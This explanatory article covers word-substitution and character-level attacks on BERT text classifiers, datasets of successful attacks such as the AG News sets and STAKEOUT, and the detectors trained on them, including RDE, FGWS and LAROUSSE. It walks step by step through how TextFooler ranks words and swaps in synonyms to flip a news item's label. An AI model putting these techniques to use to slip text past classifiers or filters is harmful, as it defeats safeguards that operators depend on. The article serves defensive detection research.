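# Datasets of successful attacks on BERT text classifiers, and the detectors trained on them

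## How an attack on a text classifier produces a labelled adversarial sentence

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or business news and sports news. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier changes its prediction, although the correct label is supposed to stay the same. Asthana, Xie and colleagues note in *TCAB* (2022) that spammers have been evading mail filters since the early 2000s. Attacks have since become much easier because free software now alters thousands of sentences at a time.

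The same software makes it easy to build datasets. Researchers run an attack against a classifier, keep every altered sentence that changed the prediction, and publish these sentences together with unaltered ones. Others then use the collection to train or test a detector, which is a second model or a simple rule used to decide whether an attack has altered a text. The detector screens the classifier's inputs without changing the classifier. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* why detection can be enough. A company that tallies reviews automatically to learn what its customers think can discard an altered review without working out its correct label.

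### The target classifier and AG News

The target classifier, meaning the model under attack, is usually a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned from a large amount of unlabelled text by filling in words that its developers had blanked out. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. For each word or word fragment, it computes a vector of 768 numbers based on both the word and the words around it.

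To turn this into a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer with one unit per category and continues the training on labelled texts. This second round of training is fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, attacked a typical specimen, whose output layer takes only the vector at the text's first position. With $h$ for that vector, the simplest output layer computes

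$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

a list of probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT's own parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct category. The probabilities matter later, because most attacks steer by them.

The texts very often come from AG News. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built this benchmark from a web corpus of 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources. They took the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology) and kept only each article's title and short description. An early version of their paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), gives category sizes ranging from 41,194 articles in Science/Technology to 81,456 in World. From each category they randomly drew 30,000 texts for training and 1,900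 for testing, for a total of 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts. The median text is 44 words long.

AG News is convenient to attack for three reasons. Fine-tuned BERT models label 94 or 95% of the test texts correctly, and since an attack only counts on a text that the classifier had right, nearly the whole test set is usable. The texts are also short, so attacking them takes fewer queries. TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), needed an average of 357 queries to BERT for an AG News text, 1,134 for a film review and 4,403 for a full-length news article. Finally, single words are strong evidence of a text's topic, so an attack that swaps words has a chance of changing the predicted label. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a linear model that just counted words and short phrases misclassified only 7.64% of the test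 texts.

Probably the biggest convenience is that the target classifier already exists. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is an open-source Python library that bundles published attacks with 82 trained models to run them on. For AG News, it includes *bert-base-uncased-ag-news* and versions of RoBERTa (BERT's architecture with a revised training procedure) and DistilBERT (a smaller, faster copy). Such a model takes little training. According to the DistilBERT model card, the developers made five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, with texts cut off at 128 tokens, and the model reached its best accuracy, 94.8%, after the first pass. TextAttack's documentation says the shared models make comparisons fairer, since comparing two attacks means little unless both face the same target. Sharing them also means that separate studies can attack the same weights.

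### What counts as a successful attack

Yoo and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the target classifier and $\mathcal{F}^*$ an oracle that always returns the correct label. An altered text $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a successful adversarial example of the original $x$ if

$$\mathcal{F}^*(x) = \mathcal{F}(x) \neq \mathcal{F}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x_{\mathrm{adv}}) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, c.$$

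The left-hand condition requires the classifier to label the original text correctly and give the altered text a different label. Each $C_i$ is a constraint that equals 1 when the two texts are close enough in some respect, such as when a sentence encoder scores their similarity above a threshold. Jin and colleagues use a single constraint of this kind, $\mathrm{Sim}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}, x) \geq \epsilon$.

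The classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the correct label has not changed, $\mathcal{F}^*(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) = \mathcal{F}^*(x)$, but the formula omits this requirement. No program can check it, because the oracle is in practice a human reader and nobody has read the altered sentence yet. Attacks use the constraints as a substitute, on the assumption that a sentence that satisfies them keeps its correct label. Every automatically built dataset inherits that assumption, which is why the definition of an adversarial example includes the word "supposed".

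### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four components.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded and scores partial progress. For classification, the goal is usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, and a candidate text scores better the less probability the classifier gives the correct label. The transformation generates possible changes, such as all the synonyms of a given word. The constraints reject changes that alter the text too much, for example by capping the share of altered words or requiring replacements to have the same part of speech. The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order. It is needed because a 44-word text with ten possible replacements for each word has $11^{44}$ versions, or about $10^{46}$, which is too many to test.

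Attacks from different papers share many of these components, so a new attack often differs from an earlier one in only one component. TextAttack's developers call a ready-made combination an attack recipe. Their 2020 paper covered 16 recipes, and the current documentation lists 24. A single command runs a recipe against a ready-made model.

### TextFooler on one news item

TextFooler works in the black-box setting, where the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted probabilities but has no access to the classifier's parameters or training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues publish an example of its attack on an AG News item whose correct label is Business. The headline is "TECH BUZZ: Yahoo, Adobe team up for new Web services". The description begins "Stepping up the battle of online search and services" and says that the two companies will build web search into Adobe's Acrobat Reader.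 The published example gives only the text before and after the attack, so the probabilities and rejected synonyms below are invented to show the arithmetic. The four replacements in the final text are real.

The attack begins by ranking the words. Suppose BERT gives the original text a probability of 0.70 for Business and 0.28 for Science/Technology. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and submits each shortened text. As long as the predicted label $Y$ holds, the importance of word $w_i$ is the drop in that label's probability:

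$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

If the text without "search" gets 0.58 for Business, "search" has an importance of 0.12. Sometimes the deletion alone is enough to change the label to some other label $\bar{Y}$. The formula then adds what the new label has gained:

$$I_{w_i} = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big).$$

Suppose that removing "services" from the headline lowers the Business score to 0.46 and raises the Science/Technology score to 0.52. The importance of "services" is then 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, the highest on the list. In this example, "search" comes next, followed by "new" at 0.08 and "Web" at 0.05. The attack then removes stop words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

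Much of the attack's success comes from this ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still labelled 80.8% of the AG News texts correctly, compared with 12.5% when they used the ranking.

TextFooler next looks for synonyms of "services". It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 from a set of word vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together. If the list included "utilities", "facilities" and "serviceable", a part-of-speech check would remove "serviceable" because it is an adjective. TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. It discards candidates that fall below the similarity threshold.

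TextFooler submits the remaining versions to BERT. The probability of Business is 0.61 with "utilities" and 0.66 with "facilities", so neither changes the label. The attack keeps "utilities", which lowers the probability more, and moves down the list. Replacing "Search" with "locating" lowers the probability to 0.56, and replacing "new" with "roman" lowers it to 0.51. When "Web" becomes "Cyberspace", Business falls to 0.44 and Science/Technology reaches 0.54, which flips the label and ends the attack. If several candidates had flipped the label at the same step, TextFooler would have chosen the one most similar to the original. If the list had run out first, the attack would have failed.

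In the altered item, Yahoo and Adobe "team up for roman Cyberspace utilities" in a battle of "online locating and services". The attack changed four of the item's 44 words, or 9%, which is a smaller share than average. Across 1,000 AG News texts, Jin and colleagues changed an average of 22.0% of the words to lower BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%.

"Roman" is not a synonym of "new", yet it got past the filters. One weakness in the published algorithm is that it compares each new version with the current, already altered text instead of the original, so small losses of similarity can add up. The TextAttack recipe makes the same comparison. It also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow replacing "search" with "locating".

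The name TextFooler covers more than one exact procedure. On AG News with BERT as the target, Jin and colleagues' figures give a success rate of 86.7%. Morris and colleagues got 79.5% with their reimplementation, which uses a word-vector threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Li, Zhang and colleagues got 56.1% when they kept the punctuation in the texts and applied the similarity check to a window of 15 words around each change. Users of a TextFooler dataset therefore need to know which version produced its sentences.

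### Five other attacks

The table gives the settings that Morris and colleagues' recipes use for TextFooler and five other attacks. None of the six recipes changes stop words.

| Attack | Where replacements come from | Search | Main limits on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word vectors | Most important word first | Word similarity of at least 0.5; part of speech; sentence similarity of at least 0.84 |
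| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | Most important word first | None beyond stop words and repeated changes |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT | Most important word first | Part of speech; sentence similarity of at least 0.936 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | Most important word first | At most 40% of words; sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |
| IGA | Nearest word vectors | Genetic algorithm | Share of words changed; word-vector distance |
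| DeepWordBug | Edits to single letters | Most important word first | At most 30 letter edits |

PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-made database that groups words by meaning. It ranks the words of a text by combining how strongly the prediction depends on each word with how far the best synonym would lower the correct label's probability. It doesn't check which sense of a word the sentence uses. TextAttack's tutorial *Explain Attacking BERT models using CAptum* includes a log of PWWS against the ready-made AG News BERT, in which the "stock" market becomes the "gillyflower" market (a stock is also a garden flower) and "US" becomes "uranium". The attack succeeded on all ten texts, which came from the training set. In one of them, changing only "Safety Net" to "Safety cyberspace" moved BERT's prediction from Business to Science/Technology, and the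 predicted label's probability rounded to 100% both before and after the change.

BAE blanks out a word and replaces it with one of BERT's predictions for the gap. The candidates fit the context but aren't necessarily synonyms of the original word. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit "the food was ___". The recipe therefore sets a very strict similarity threshold. Morris and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 16.9% of AG News texts, with 7.4% of the words changed.

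The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also takes its candidates from BERT but leaves the original word in place while BERT computes them. Li, Ma and colleagues reason that if "cat" is removed from "I like the cat", BERT is just as likely to predict "dog", whereas predictions made with "cat" present stay closer to its meaning. A single pass also yields candidates for every position in the text. The attack blanks words out only when ranking them, a step in which TextFooler deletes them. On AG News it cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, changing 15.4% of the words and using 213 queries per text. This was a slightly larger drop than TextFooler achieved, with fewer changes.

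The Improved Genetic Algorithm (IGA) maintains a population of altered versions of the text and uses no ranking. Over many rounds, it changes words in each version, recombines pairs of versions and favours those that mislead the classifier most. Its replacement words come from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler's, but no sentence encoder checks the result. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, IGA turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic", which changes the correct label as well as the predicted one. Population searches are also slow. Morris and colleagues ran theirs on 100 film reviews instead of 1,000 because the full number took more than four days.

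DeepWordBug is the only one of the six attacks in the table that changes characters rather than whole words. It picks important words and inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters in them. It changed the same film sentence to "the acting is aateurish", and the prediction went from Negative at 63.7% to Positive at 91.2%. A likely reason is that BERT's vocabulary has no entry for the misspelling, so the model processes it as a string of fragments, although a human can still read it easily. On AG News the attack succeeded 60.7% of the time.

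The TextAttack documentation advises against ranking the attacks by these success rates, because a higher rate may come from a better search, a better source of replacements or looser constraints. For example, BAE and BERT-Attack both take their candidates from BERT, but the BAE recipe requires a sentence similarity of 0.936 and the BERT-Attack recipe requires 0.2. The name of an attack is therefore only a partial description of the sentences a detector receives.

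### From attack log to dataset

The attack software skips any text that the classifier already misclassifies, since there is no correct prediction to overturn. The attack on each remaining text either succeeds or fails, and only the successes go into the dataset.

Jin and colleagues' results imply that BERT would label about 7,160 of the 7,600 AG News test texts correctly, and that TextFooler would turn roughly 6,200 of these into adversarial examples. BAE, with a success rate of 16.9%, would yield about 1,200. A weak attack produces a small dataset, made up of the texts whose classification was easiest to change.

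The builders then add clean texts, which are unaltered texts from the same source and may or may not be the originals of the attacked ones. They label each text adversarial or clean according to where it came from, so nobody has to read it to assign the label. This label is separate from the topic label. The Yahoo item's AG News topic is still Business, though BERT now predicts Science/Technology, and a detector should label it adversarial. Careful builders record both labels and BERT's prediction, along with the original wording, the attack and the target classifier.

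The last step is to split the texts into training, validation and test sets. Asthana and colleagues use a 60/20/20 split and keep all versions of the same original in one set. Otherwise, six attacks on one headline could put near-copies of it in different sets, and a detector could score well by memorising the headline.

If failed attacks are left out of the dataset, a detector trained on it gets no examples of altered texts that don't fool the classifier. Someone attacking a real system submits those texts too. Yoo and colleagues note that including failed attacks would make the detection task harder and possibly more realistic.

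### How to score a detector

Detection is now an ordinary two-class problem. The detector computes a suspicion score $s(x)$ for a text and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Write $TP$ for the number of adversarial examples it flags, $FN$ for those it misses, $FP$ for the clean texts it flags by mistake and $TN$ for those it lets through. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

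Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so recall alone is not very informative. Yoo and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. (Their verbal definition of the true positive rate describes precision, but they plot it against the false positive rate in the standard way, so it makes sense to read their figures as recall.) The AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, does not depend on a choice of threshold. Leaving ties aside, it equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher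 score than a random clean text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A detector's F1 depends on the proportion of adversarial texts in the test set, so an F1 from a balanced benchmark does not apply where attacks are rare. For example, a hypothetical detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, tested on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean texts, flags 800 of the adversarial texts and 100 of the clean ones. Its precision is 89% and its F1 is 0.84. If only 10 texts in 1,000 are adversarial, which is still a lot for most real systems, the same detector catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its precision falls to about 7% and its F1 to about 0.14. Recall, false positive rate and AUC stay the same because they do not depend on the proportion of adversarial texts. A 10% false positive rate is also high for anyone who has to deal with the false alarms.

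### Two meanings of transfer

Papers on attacks often report "transferability", meaning whether a sentence built to fool one classifier also fools another. Jin and colleagues tested this on film reviews by giving TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT to two older kinds of network. These networks labelled 84.1% and 85.1% of the examples correctly, compared with just under 90% of unaltered reviews, so the examples had lost most of their effect. The examples transferred better on a task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where two other models were 58.2% and 54.6% accurate. Li, Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast with BERT-Attack. On examples built against the base version of BERT, the large version was 86% accurate for film reviews but only 43% accurate for sentence pairs. Neither group ran this test on AG News.

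Detector transfer is how well a trained detector works on attacks, source datasets or target classifiers that were not included in its training. An attack that appears only in the test is called a held-out attack. A detector may still work on an adversarial sentence that fails to transfer between classifiers. Suppose the Yahoo item fools BERT, but RoBERTa still labels it Business. The text is the same for both models, so a detector that looks for odd wording could flag it in either case. A detector that uses the target classifier's probabilities might not flag it with RoBERTa, because those probabilities look different when the classifier isn't fooled. Experiments on detector transfer also differ in what they change. A detector trained on TextFooler and tested on DeepWordBug is tested on a new attack with familiar source texts, while one trained on AG News and tested on film reviews may be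 tested on a familiar attack with unfamiliar source texts, and a good result in one test doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

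## The 2022 word-substitution benchmark and its extension to nine attacks

Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to run one attack on 5,000 film reviews, or about half a minute per review. In 2022 they released a benchmark of texts they had already attacked, so that other researchers could test detectors without repeating the work. They also published a detector that learns only from clean texts. Such a detector sees no attacks in training, so prior exposure can't explain why it catches some attacks more often than others.

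### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark combines four attacks, four source datasets and four target classifiers. Three of the attacks are the TextAttack versions of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. The fourth is TF-adjusted, a stricter TextFooler that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. A change that passes these filters can be as small as replacing "film" with "films", which turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive on a review that begins "Skip the film". The tighter constraints cut the attack's success rate on IMDB film reviews from 85.0% to 13.9%.

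The target classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network (a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time). Yoo and colleagues tested detectors only on BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the size of each source dataset.

| Source dataset | Labels | Median length | Original test texts | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 161 words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
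| AG News | Four news topics | 44 words | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentence from a film review | 16 words | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Yelp | Positive or negative restaurant review | 152 words | 38,000 | 5,000 |

The last column seems to count attempts, because the weaker attacks can't have produced that many successes. Against BERT on AG News, TextFooler succeeded 81% of the time, PWWS 57%, BAE 14% and TF-adjusted 5%. BERT labels about 7,160 of the test texts correctly, so these rates correspond to roughly 5,800, 4,100, 1,000 and 360 adversarial examples. On SST-2, TF-adjusted produced only about 80 examples from 1,700 texts, so Yoo and colleagues left that combination out. With two classifiers, 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier remain.

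### Two ways to pair clean and attacked texts

A test set also needs clean texts, and Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to choose them.

In Yoo and colleagues' Scenario 1, the researcher draws two non-overlapping groups of test texts. The researcher attacks one group, keeps the altered texts that fool the classifier, and uses the other group as the clean texts. This allows any ratio of adversarial to clean texts. Yoo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers, with at most 2,000 adversarial examples for IMDB and AG News and 1,000 for SST-2.

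With paired samples (Scenario 2), a single group of texts supplies both the clean and the adversarial examples. The test set includes all of the group's texts as clean examples, even those the classifier gets wrong, along with the successful attacks on them. Every adversarial example therefore appears alongside its original, so a detector can't do well by picking up an accidental difference in subject matter between two samples.

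Pairing also fixes the proportion of adversarial texts. Suppose the group has $n$ texts, the classifier labels a share $a$ of them correctly, and the attack succeeds on a share $r$ of those. The test set then has $n$ clean texts and $arn$ adversarial ones, so the adversarial share is

$$\frac{ar}{1+ar}.$$

For BERT on AG News, $a$ is 0.942. The test set is 43% adversarial for TextFooler, 35% for PWWS, 12% for BAE and 4.5% for TF-adjusted.

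These shares have a large effect on F1. On TF-adjusted examples from AG News, Yoo and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.95 with separate samples and 0.47 with paired ones, although its recall fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the larger number of clean texts, 10% of which the detector wrongly flags in either case. Its AUC changed by less than 0.01 on all four attacks, so the detector doesn't seem to have relied on differences between the samples. Anyone comparing F1 scores across papers has to check which arrangement each paper used. Both arrangements leave out failed attacks, which make detection much harder when the attack is subtle.

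### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), uses $z$, the 768-number vector that BERT passes to its output layer. The vectors of business stories form one cluster, those of sports stories another, and so on. An attacked text receives a label that its content doesn't support, so its vector is likely to be unusual for that label. RDE estimates how densely the vectors of clean training texts fill each region of this space and flags any text whose vector lies in a sparse region.

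To estimate density, Yoo and colleagues assume that the vectors of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. Taking the negative logarithm of the density gives a suspicion score,

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_{\hat y})^{T}\Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\hat y}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_{\hat y} + \text{constant},$$

where $\hat y$ is the label that BERT predicts. The correct label is unknown when a text arrives, so the detector can't use it. For the altered Yahoo item, which BERT assigns to Science/Technology, RDE measures how far the vector lies from those of ordinary Science/Technology stories.

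The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to how much the class varies in each direction. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently) and $\lambda_j$ the variances along them. The squared distance is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{768}\frac{\big(v_j^{T}(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

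Fitting the Gaussian with the ordinary mean and covariance of the training vectors is risky because this formula magnifies small errors in directions with little variance. Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest variances were around $10^{-12}$, probably because many of BERT's 768 features are redundant. An error of only 0.001 in the mean along such a direction adds $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-12}$, or a million, to the squared distance. Noise in uninformative directions can therefore outweigh the real signal.

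RDE avoids this by first reducing each vector to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the straight-line directions along which the data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after an implicit mapping $\phi$ into a larger space, where it can pick up curved patterns. The method never has to compute $\phi$, because it needs only the similarity between pairs of vectors:

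$$\phi(z)^{T}\phi(z') = k(z,z') = \exp(-\beta\lVert z-z'\rVert^2).$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. After centring the similarities, the method finds the leading eigenvectors $\alpha^{(p)}$ of the matrix of all pairwise similarities between training texts. With suitable scaling, the $p$-th coordinate of a new text is $\sum_i \alpha_i^{(p)}k(z_i,z)$, a weighted sum of its similarities to the training texts. Yoo and colleagues used a sample of 8,000 training texts to limit the matrix to 64 million entries.

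A second problem is that a few unusual training texts can shift the mean and inflate the covariance. RDE limits their influence with the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), which looks for the $h$ of a class's $N$ training vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant grows with the volume of the Gaussian's ellipsoid, so MCD in effect picks the most compact core of the class and ignores the rest. Checking every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts with a random subset, fits a Gaussian to it, keeps the $h$ vectors closest to the mean, and refits until the determinant stops falling.

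Yoo and colleagues used the default $h = (N+P+1)/2$, where $N$ is the number of sampled texts per topic and $P = 100$ is the number of retained dimensions. For AG News, $N$ is about 2,000 and $h$ is about 1,050, so the final mean and covariance come from just over half of the clean texts.

Yoo and colleagues set the score's threshold so that RDE flags 10% of clean texts. Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds and requires no adversarial examples. It needs access to the classifier's internal vectors and some of its training texts, which a company protecting its own classifier would have.

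### FGWS and the search for rare words

The main competing method in Yoo and colleagues' experiments was frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, after noticing that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it removed had an average log frequency of 6.9 in the training set (about 1,000 occurrences), and the words it inserted had an average of 4.4 (about 80). Random synonym swaps produced an even bigger drop, from 7.6 to 3.4, so the cause is probably the synonym lists, since most synonyms of a common word are rarer.

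FGWS tries to undo the attack and then checks whether the prediction changes. Let $\phi(w)$ now stand for the log frequency of word $w$ in the training set. FGWS takes every word of a text $X$ with $\phi(w)$ below a threshold $\delta$ and looks up related words in WordNet and in a set of word vectors. It substitutes the most frequent related word, provided that this is more common than the one already there. If $y$ is the label predicted for $X$ and $X'$ is the text after the substitutions, FGWS flags $X$ when

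$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma,$$

that is, when the substitutions lower the probability of the predicted label by more than $\gamma$.

Mozes and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa rated positive with a probability of 99.9%. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the prediction became negative at 56.3%. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", which restored the positive prediction at 99.9%. The probability of "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points, a clear sign of an attack. In a clean text, replacing a rare word with a common synonym usually has little effect on the prediction.

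Mozes and colleagues chose the threshold $\delta$ once for each dataset and classifier, using examples from a simple baseline attack, and then set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. Yoo and colleagues instead tuned $\delta$ separately on held-out examples of each attack. This gave FGWS an advantage that RDE didn't have, possibly a large one. For PWWS examples from IMDB with RoBERTa as the target, FGWS had a recall of 76.4% in the original experiments and 92.1% in those of Yoo and colleagues, although the two groups also used different implementations of PWWS.

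FGWS is poorly suited to detecting attacks that misspell words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) leaves FGWS out of the tests on DeepWordBug and another character-level attack because the method struggles to find synonyms for words with altered letters. RDE doesn't depend on finding synonyms, and Yoo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.91 for it on AG News texts with artificial typing errors, with BERT as the target classifier.

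### Results on AG News and SST-2

The table gives recall on AG News with BERT as the target classifier, at a false positive rate of 10% and with separate samples. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under GPT-2, a language model. The plain Gaussian uses the ordinary mean and covariance of BERT's vectors.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.7% | 70.8% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
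| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| Plain Gaussian | 77.8% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 71.0% |
| RDE without MCD | 96.2% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| RDE | 95.8% | 88.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |

These figures must be recall, not precision. In a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, a detector that flags 10% of the clean texts can have a precision of at most 1/1.1, or 90.9%, and RDE's figures exceed that on three of the four attacks.

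The detectors based on wording did much worse on BAE and TF-adjusted. Both attacks have strict similarity constraints, and BAE's replacements also tend to suit the context, so few of the inserted words are odd enough to stand out. RDE, by contrast, had its highest recall on these two attacks. It measures where BERT's vector ends up, and even a substitution that looks harmless to a reader has to move that vector to the wrong side of a decision boundary.

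PWWS was the exception. It has no similarity constraint, so it inserts words like "gillyflower", which FGWS can look up in WordNet and reverse. FGWS caught slightly more of these examples than RDE at the 10% setting, but RDE was better over all thresholds, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.91.

In the table, kernel PCA accounts for most of RDE's improvement over the plain Gaussian. MCD adds a few points on BAE and TF-adjusted but lowers the result by about one point on PWWS. Kernel PCA's ability to capture curved patterns also matters. On TextFooler examples from IMDB, it gave a recall of 96.3%, compared with 89.5% for ordinary PCA.

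The 98.2% for TF-adjusted is somewhat uncertain, since that attack yields only a few hundred AG News examples. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lower RDE recall on the same benchmark for TF-adjusted (92.2%) and BAE (89.6%), with almost no change on the other two attacks. RDE was also somewhat weaker with RoBERTa as the target, where its recall on AG News ranged from 84.5% on PWWS to 94.4% on TF-adjusted. It is also less accurate against attacks that continue past the decision boundary.

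RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. On SST-2, however, even the best detector often did poorly. With BERT as the target, RDE's recall was 66.1% on TextFooler, 54.3% on PWWS and 48.0% on BAE. FGWS's recall on the same attacks was 60.8%, 79.9% and 34.7%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that short sentences are the cause. If so, length seems to matter mainly for very short texts, since RDE does about as well on AG News as on IMDB, even though AG News items are much closer in length to SST-2 sentences than to IMDB reviews.

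### What these figures mean when attacks are rare

Even with a recall of 95.8%, most of the texts that RDE flags can be clean if attacks are rare. Suppose that attackers have altered 1% of the 10,000 texts that reach a news classifier, and that RDE performs as it did on TextFooler. It would flag about 96 of the 100 adversarial texts and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged texts would be adversarial.

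In general, if $\pi$ is the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Even if RDE caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 8.8% to 9.2%. For half of the texts it flags to be adversarial, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1% with no loss of recall.

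A stricter threshold inevitably lets more attacks through. Mozes and colleagues measured the recall of FGWS at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, with RoBERTa as the target classifier. Recall ranged from 33.6% to 90.0% on IMDB and from 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the application and expect the 10% standard to become stricter as detectors improve.

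The harm from 990 false alarms depends on what happens to flagged texts. A company that tallies reviews could discard the flagged ones and lose a tenth of its clean data. This is harmless if the discarded reviews resemble the others, but they may not, because RDE is most likely to flag unusual texts. A moderation team that had to read every flagged text would spend over 90% of its time on clean ones.

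### STAKEOUT and its nine attacks

Yoo and colleagues' benchmark consists entirely of word-level attacks. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) broadened it in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, which introduced a benchmark called STAKEOUT. They kept the four attacks and added five:

- IGA, the genetic algorithm that swaps words
- DeepWordBug, which edits letters in important words
- TextBugger, which swaps, deletes and substitutes characters
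- an attack by Pruthi and colleagues that imitates typing errors
- an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues that replaces words with neighbours in a word-vector space and uses a language model to check the result

They ran these attacks against BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, AG News and IMDB, dropping Yelp and the two older networks. The attacks averaged 800 queries per text.

TextFooler and Kuleshov's attack had the highest success rates. Success rates differed little between BERT and RoBERTa targets but varied by more than 20 percentage points between source datasets. IGA failed on IMDB, so STAKEOUT has no examples for that combination. Colombo and colleagues also tried CheckList, which changes details such as names, places and numbers, and input reduction, which removes words from the text, but both were too weak to include. Other attacks crashed. CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed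 in 2020, is on the list of attacks considered but not among the final nine, so it was probably one of those that crashed.

STAKEOUT contains only attacks that existing software could run with at least some success, so an attacker with other tools may produce texts unlike any in the dataset.

### LAROUSSE and halfspace-mass depth

Colombo and colleagues' detector, LAROUSSE, uses the same vector $z$ as RDE and also compares it with the training texts of the predicted class, but it measures how typical $z$ is by halfspace-mass depth. This score is high for points near the centre of a cloud and low for points at its edge.

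A flat cut through the space divides it into two halves, called halfspaces. For a distribution $P$ of training vectors, the depth of $z$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{HM}}(z,P) = \mathbb{E}_{H\sim Q}\,[P(H)],$$

the average share of training vectors that lie on the same side of a random cut as $z$. The symbol $Q$ stands for the rule that generates the cuts. A vector in the middle of the cloud is usually on the more crowded side, so its depth is high. A vector outside the cloud finds itself more often on the emptier side.

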